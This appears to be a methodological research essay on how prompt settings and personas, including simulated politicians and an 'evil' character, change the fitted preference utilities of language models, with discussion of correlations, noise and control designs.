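World events include a nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which would be far apart in any sensible ranking. The human-life outcomes concern averting one death or adding a year of life in each of seven regions. If reasoning leads the models to value the regions almost equally, as the original paper's first author reported, small errors are enough to change their order. This could explain the lower correlation for human life even if the models don't hold conflicting values in different settings.

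Some changes would still matter to anyone using the results to assess safety. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death when it was planning a school essay, but it did so for none of them when given the bare question.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Unlike the earlier rates, these divide one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero. The ratio can become very large when the second outcome's utility is near zero, which probably explains why a few pairs changed more than a hundredfold. The factor of 2.47 also includes sampling error, so it would be easier to interpret beside the same calculation for five repeats of one setting.

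Their controls for rewording and temperature come from a separate experiment, in which the models compared countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%) and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), which is about what chance would produce. But the tests used only the roughly 80% of trials in which the model chose the same country in both orders. This excluded many of the closest comparisons, where a paraphrase was most likely to change the answer.

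It is debatable whether a change of setting belongs in the noise floor. Someone with fixed values should give the same answer in a news article and a Reddit post, but a model might reasonably tailor its answers to the audience. In that respect, a setting resembles a weak persona. Changes of setting are still a useful comparison for an actual persona. If a persona's full ranking correlates at 0.96 with the default assistant's, the persona has changed the ranking no more than a new writing task typically does.

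Asking the default assistant the bare question is also a setting. It produced the second most unusual rankings of the five, after the Reddit post, and the model's reasoning read like a formal essay. A persona that makes the model write casually could therefore shift its utilities as the Reddit setting did, even if the character's values stayed the same. A control persona with the same casual style would help separate the effect of style from a change in values.

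*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether one ranking can describe a model's preferences. The study asked open models about each pair under four prompt variants and in both orders, on subjects ranging from the populations of places to moral dilemmas. Several underlying rankings predicted the choices better than one.

Pooling choices across wordings could hide opposing preferences. Suppose a model ranks x above y above z under half of the wordings and reverses that order under the other half. Utilities fitted to the pooled choices would be equal for all three, so the model would look indifferent even though it had a strong preference under every wording. A persona that made the model follow the first ranking under every wording would then appear to create a preference, when it had only selected one that the model already showed half the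 time. Fitting utilities separately for each wording before pooling them would distinguish opposing preferences from indifference.

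## How far personas move fitted utilities

Researchers can compare the correlation between two personas' fitted utilities directly with cross-format correlations if both cover similar outcomes.

### Simulated politicians

Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play more than 30 American politicians and party averages, and fitted each persona's utilities for 150 policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. The utilities of the Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas, both on the left, correlated at 0.98. The utilities of the Sanders and Donald Trump personas correlated at 0.13, the lowest figure for any pair.

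A correlation r is easier to picture as the share of pairs that two personas put in the same order. If the utilities are roughly normally distributed, that share is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. It comes to 94% for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez and 54% for Sanders and Trump. Two unrelated rankings would agree on 50%, so the simulated Trump is not a reversed Sanders.

The gap between Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is no larger than the gaps that format changes produce. With no persona, rankings correlated at 0.96 on average across Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks. The fits therefore can't distinguish the two politicians. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez may actually agree on nearly all 150 proposals, or Llama may give the same generic left-wing answers for both.

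The gap between Sanders and Trump is far outside that range. Even on human life, the least stable topic in Trhlik and colleagues' study, the two most different settings correlated at 0.71. Random sampling is also unlikely to explain the gap. If the errors in the fits are independent, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could correlate at 0.98 only if both fits had a reliability of at least 0.96. By the formula that corrects for unreliability, noise alone could then lower the correlation between Sanders and Trump to 0.13 only if Trump's fit had a reliability of about 0.02. His fitted utilities would then be almost pure noise.

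A correlation of, for example, 0.85 between the fitted utilities of two other politicians would be hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues tested rewording on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without personas, so there is no matching estimate of how much rewording alone changes the utilities of a politician played by Llama. Refitting each politician's utilities under a second wording would provide that estimate.

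The 0.13 also doesn't measure how far either persona moved Llama from its default. The default assistants of many models cluster together on a map of these policy utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues connect this with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. If Llama's default is near Sanders, the prompt "You are Bernie Sanders" may change little, and the Trump prompt may account for most of the gap.

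### Choosing between tasks

Gilg and colleagues asked models which of two tasks they would rather do, not which state of the world they preferred. The 6,000 tasks included real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Each pair appeared in one order, chosen at random, so an order effect adds noise but should not favour any particular task. The study covers Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open model, but the correlations between personas come from Gemma.

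There were five personas besides the default assistant and the mathematician. The strategist craves influence, the contrarian wants whatever most people would pass over, and the slacker avoids effort. Aura is an AI that believes it has subjective experience. The evil persona, Damien Kross, enjoys other people's suffering. For these five and the mathematician, correlations with the default assistant ranged from −0.146 for the evil persona to about 0.45. The table lists some of these results alongside those for the politicians, with the share of pairs calculated from the formula above.

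| Two sets of utilities | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | 0.98 | 94% |
| Default with and without "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.975 | 93% |
| Aura and a poet | 0.79 | 79% |
| Mathematician and strategist | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sanders and Trump | 0.13 | 54% |
| Evil persona and default | −0.146 | 45% |
| Evil persona and slacker | −0.27 | 41% |

The evil persona and the default assistant still agree on about 45 pairs in 100, so their preferences are not exact opposites. But the persona's correlation with the default is negative by more than chance would explain, since chance would typically move a correlation by about 0.03 even with only 1,000 tasks.

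Each persona's correlation with the default depends on the outcomes in the set, so the table does not establish that the evil persona changes a model more than the Trump persona does. Only about one task in ten came from the collection of harmful requests, and a larger share would probably have made the evil persona's correlation more negative.

Some of the fall in correlation from 1 could be noise. Gilg and colleagues refitted the default assistant's utilities five times, leaving out one source of tasks each time, and the refits correlated with the original fit at 0.931 to 0.990. The refits reused the same answers about the remaining tasks, so fits to fresh answers would presumably agree less.

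A second result gives a lower limit on the reliability of the default's utilities. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's internal activity. Its predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.867 with the default's utilities from a separate run. No prediction can correlate with a noisy measurement above the square root of the measurement's reliability, so the reliability must be at least 0.867², or 0.75. If a persona had the same underlying ranking as the default, its correlation with the default could then fall to 0.45 only if the persona's own reliability were 0.27 or less.

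All six effects therefore look too large to be sampling noise, and the evil persona's effect is also much larger than any rewording effect measured so far. But these checks cover only the default assistant under one wording. The personas' own cross-format correlations are unknown, and could be low for a persona that answers erratically.

These personas are also poor guides to what an ordinary persona does. Gilg and colleagues began with 15, measured their utilities on 500 tasks, and chose a final set whose utilities differed widely, treating correlations above 0.75 as redundant. They replaced the poet with Aura for this reason. The evil persona was the only one of the 15 whose utilities correlated negatively with the default's.

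The prompts also nearly dictate the answers. The mathematician is told that creative writing is a waste of time, and Aura is even told which kind of task to pick when offered two. Unsurprisingly, the mathematician ranked a scene for a romantic comedy near the bottom. The slacker is more informative because its prompt mentions only effort, yet its three least-preferred tasks were all harmful requests, as were the default assistant's. The persona changed part of the ranking but left the aversion to harm in place.

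### Control personas

A persona lengthens the prompt and turns the conversation into fiction, and a model playing a character may refuse less often. A control persona shows how much of a change in utilities comes from these side effects.

Suppose noise is small and the default assistant's utilities correlate at 0.80 with those of a retired schoolteacher persona. A researcher adds a control persona, a stamp collector with an equally long biography, whose utilities also correlate at 0.80 with the default's. If the two personas' utilities correlate at 0.97 with each other, both prompts have moved the utilities in the same direction, and the schoolteacher's values explain little of the change. If they correlate at about 0.64 (0.80 × 0.80), the two changes are unrelated, and each character has its own effect.

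Gilg and colleagues used Aura as a control in a test of the probe. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and added replies that carried out the request. The probe, which read Gemma's activity at the end of the reply, scored the harmless versions 4.52 points higher under the default assistant and the harmful versions 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. Under Aura, the gap shrank but did not reverse, so persona text alone does not explain the reversal.

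If Aura shrinks the gap, some of the 5.67-point change under the evil persona could come from adding any vivid character. Aura works as a control for this one reversal, but it would be a bad baseline for the utilities as a whole because its prompt describes strong preferences about tasks.

The biographies with interchangeable endings offer a tighter control. One version ends with a love of vintage postcards, and others end with either fascination or boredom with some subject. Comparing the fascinated and bored versions cancels the effects of length and role-play. Each comparison covered 50 tasks, and the probe's ratings shifted most in favour of the task matching the subject in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Chance would produce about one such result on each model. A study of political utilities could use the same design, replacing the sentence about postcards with one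 about politics.

### What the probe adds

Answers alone can't show whether a persona's choices arise in the same way as the default assistant's. When Gemma played the evil persona, the probe's ratings correlated with that persona's utilities at 0.243. The correlation should have been about −0.146, or slightly closer to zero, if the probe could detect only what the default would prefer. So some of the internal activity that normally marks a preferred task marks the tasks the evil persona prefers when Gemma plays that persona.

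The reversal on harmful requests supports this reading. Gilg and colleagues trained a comparable formula on a separate model that only encodes the text, and its ratings did not reverse under the evil persona, so the words of the conversation don't seem sufficient to produce the change. The researchers could also make the evil persona choose harmless tasks against its own prompt by strengthening the same pattern of activity for one task and weakening it for the other. This counts against the idea that the pattern merely reflects obedience to the persona.

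The sharing is only partial, however. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only after the reply, while on Qwen the gap narrowed towards zero without crossing it. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen instead of prompting for it, the default's probe had a near-zero correlation (−0.10) with the character's utilities.

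### From elicited preferences to games

A persona's stated preferences may not carry over to decisions that affect someone else's payoff. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this on three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model answered 15 preference tests, most adapted from behavioural economics, in which it divided money or paid to help the environment. It also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy was stated in the prompt.

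In the public goods game, contributing tokens raises the players' total earnings but costs the contributor. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose some of what they kept if their joint contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. All three also affect an environmental score, which makes it possible to describe every outcome with one formula:

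U = m[(1 − a) × own + a × partner] − q × |own − partner| + v × environment

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight given to the partner's earnings, q is the weight against inequality and v is the weight on the environment. m, v and the absolute value of q add up to 1. A token for the partner is worth as much as a token for oneself when a is 0.5.

With no persona, the tests gave a value of about 0.5 for a in all three models, but in every game the value was close to zero. The environmental weight was also much lower in the games. One possible explanation is that the models plan badly over several rounds, so Abels and colleagues looked at final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. In all three models and all three games, the model's choices earned it more than its test answers had predicted.

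The researchers then wrote 24 personas with set preferences, 23 of which had defined targets for the weights. One persona cares only about its own earnings, and another only about the environment. The fitted weights matched the targets fairly well, with correlations of 0.83 in the tests and 0.87 to 0.92 in the games. These correlations pool different kinds of weight, and many of the targets are extreme, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Personas with targets in the middle of the range were hard to tell apart by their fitted weights. In the games, personas with intended money weights of one-third and one-half had fitted weights of 0.47 and 0.48.

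Without a persona, moving from tests to games changed the default assistant's value of a by about 0.5, which gives a baseline for judging persona effects. In the games, telling a persona to care directly only about other people's earnings instead of only its own changed a by 0.88, from 0.05 to 0.93. This effect is larger than the baseline, but a milder instruction could easily have a smaller effect than the change of setting.

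A persona's effect can also vary between games. For the persona that cares only about the environment, the fitted environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. In the common-pool game, restraint often protects both the resource and the player's own earnings, so it is harder to infer the motive from the choices. The low weight there may therefore not mean that the models ignored the instruction.

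Weights fitted in one game generally predicted weights in another better than the tests did, especially for money and the environment. Researchers who want to know how a persona will act in games should therefore measure it in games. But Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each persona and one description of each game, so some of the differences between settings could come from phrasing. Their "Control" condition is the default assistant with no persona, so they also can't separate the effects of a persona's values from the effects of adding any persona at all.

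### Reordered, stretched or indifferent

A persona can change choices without changing which outcomes rank highest. The table shows four sets of utilities, each with a spread of 1, for outcomes A, B and C.

| Utilities of A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C | Correlation with default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 2, 1, 0 | 76% | 76% | 92% | 1 |
| Stretched: 4, 2, 0 | 92% | 92% | 99.8% | 1 |
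| More indifferent: 1, 0.5, 0 | 64% | 64% | 76% | 1 |
| Reordered: 1, 2, 0 | 24% | 92% | 76% | 0.5 |

Only the reordered persona has different priorities from the default. The stretched and indifferent personas make the same choices as the default, the first more decisively and the second less. Researchers who reported only changes in percentages might treat all three as shifts in values.

The indifferent persona has a correlation of 1 in the table, but its measured correlation would be lower because the gaps between its outcomes are smaller relative to the noise. A nearly indifferent Trump persona would have a correlation near zero with Sanders without holding any opposing views. Its utilities under two different wordings would also have a correlation near zero, whereas those of a persona with firm but different views would be highly correlated. Indifference can't explain the evil persona's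 negative correlation, because noise pulls a correlation towards zero, not below it.

To separate stretching from reordering, a researcher can try to predict the persona's choices from the default assistant's utilities multiplied by a single number. If separate utilities for the persona predict new choices no better, there is no sign of reordering. Zhou and colleagues make this kind of comparison between single and separate multipliers, and their measure of improvement can't rise just because every effect has grown by the same factor. Stretching was common and sometimes large, with the average persona effect after training ranging from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model.

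The model that Abels and colleagues fitted to games separates two further kinds of inconsistency. A precision parameter controls how closely choices follow the utilities, much like the multiplier above. A lapse rate gives the share of choices made at random, regardless of the utilities. The two have similar effects when outcomes are close in utility, but their effects differ when one outcome is clearly better. For example, when the utility gap is 6, the default is practically certain to choose the better outcome. A persona with half the precision would still choose it 98% of the time, while one that picks at random on a fifth of its choices would do so only 90% of the time. Persona studies should therefore include some easy pairs, even though these provide little information about contested values.

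### Holding a preference or portraying one

A model that has taken on a villain's preferences would give the same answers as one that accurately predicts what a villain would choose, so the size of a persona effect can't distinguish the two. A correlation of −0.9 with the default would be just as ambiguous as −0.146.

Behaviour outside the choice task is more informative. Gemma's evil persona sounded fairly evil when answering questions about itself, averaging 3.14 on a scale where the default assistant scored about 1. But when Gilg and colleagues gave it harmful requests directly, it complied with none of them until they altered the model's internal activity. So a persona that ranks harmful tasks differently may still not carry them out, at least in a model with safety training.

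Persona effects can also be tested for persistence. Kovač and colleagues' prompted characters drifted back towards the default in long conversations, but preferences that come from training can last longer. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained personalities into models and then told the models to adopt the opposite ones. The trained tendency still affected decisions in 73.9% of 138 comparisons, while the difference in decisions reversed in the other 26.1%. About half of the differences would have kept their direction by chance if training had left no trace, so the 73.9% is weaker evidence of persistence than it first looks.

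Some researchers think of every persona as a mask worn by the same underlying agent. If that agent had the default assistant's preferences, probes trained on other personas should err towards those preferences. Gilg and colleagues found that in 28 of 30 comparisons, the probes' predictions were closer to the preferences of the persona they were trained on than to the default's. This counts against the idea that the default's preferences underlie every persona, but it doesn't show that any persona's preferences are held in a deeper sense.

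The default assistant's utilities can also fail a test of this kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* told seven models that if their essay or other piece of work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In 51.2% of decided comparisons, judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly, and this rate is no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, since their entries won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt directly appealed for effort and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". So if a persona's fitted utilities also fail to motivate better work, that alone would not show that the persona is less genuine than the default.
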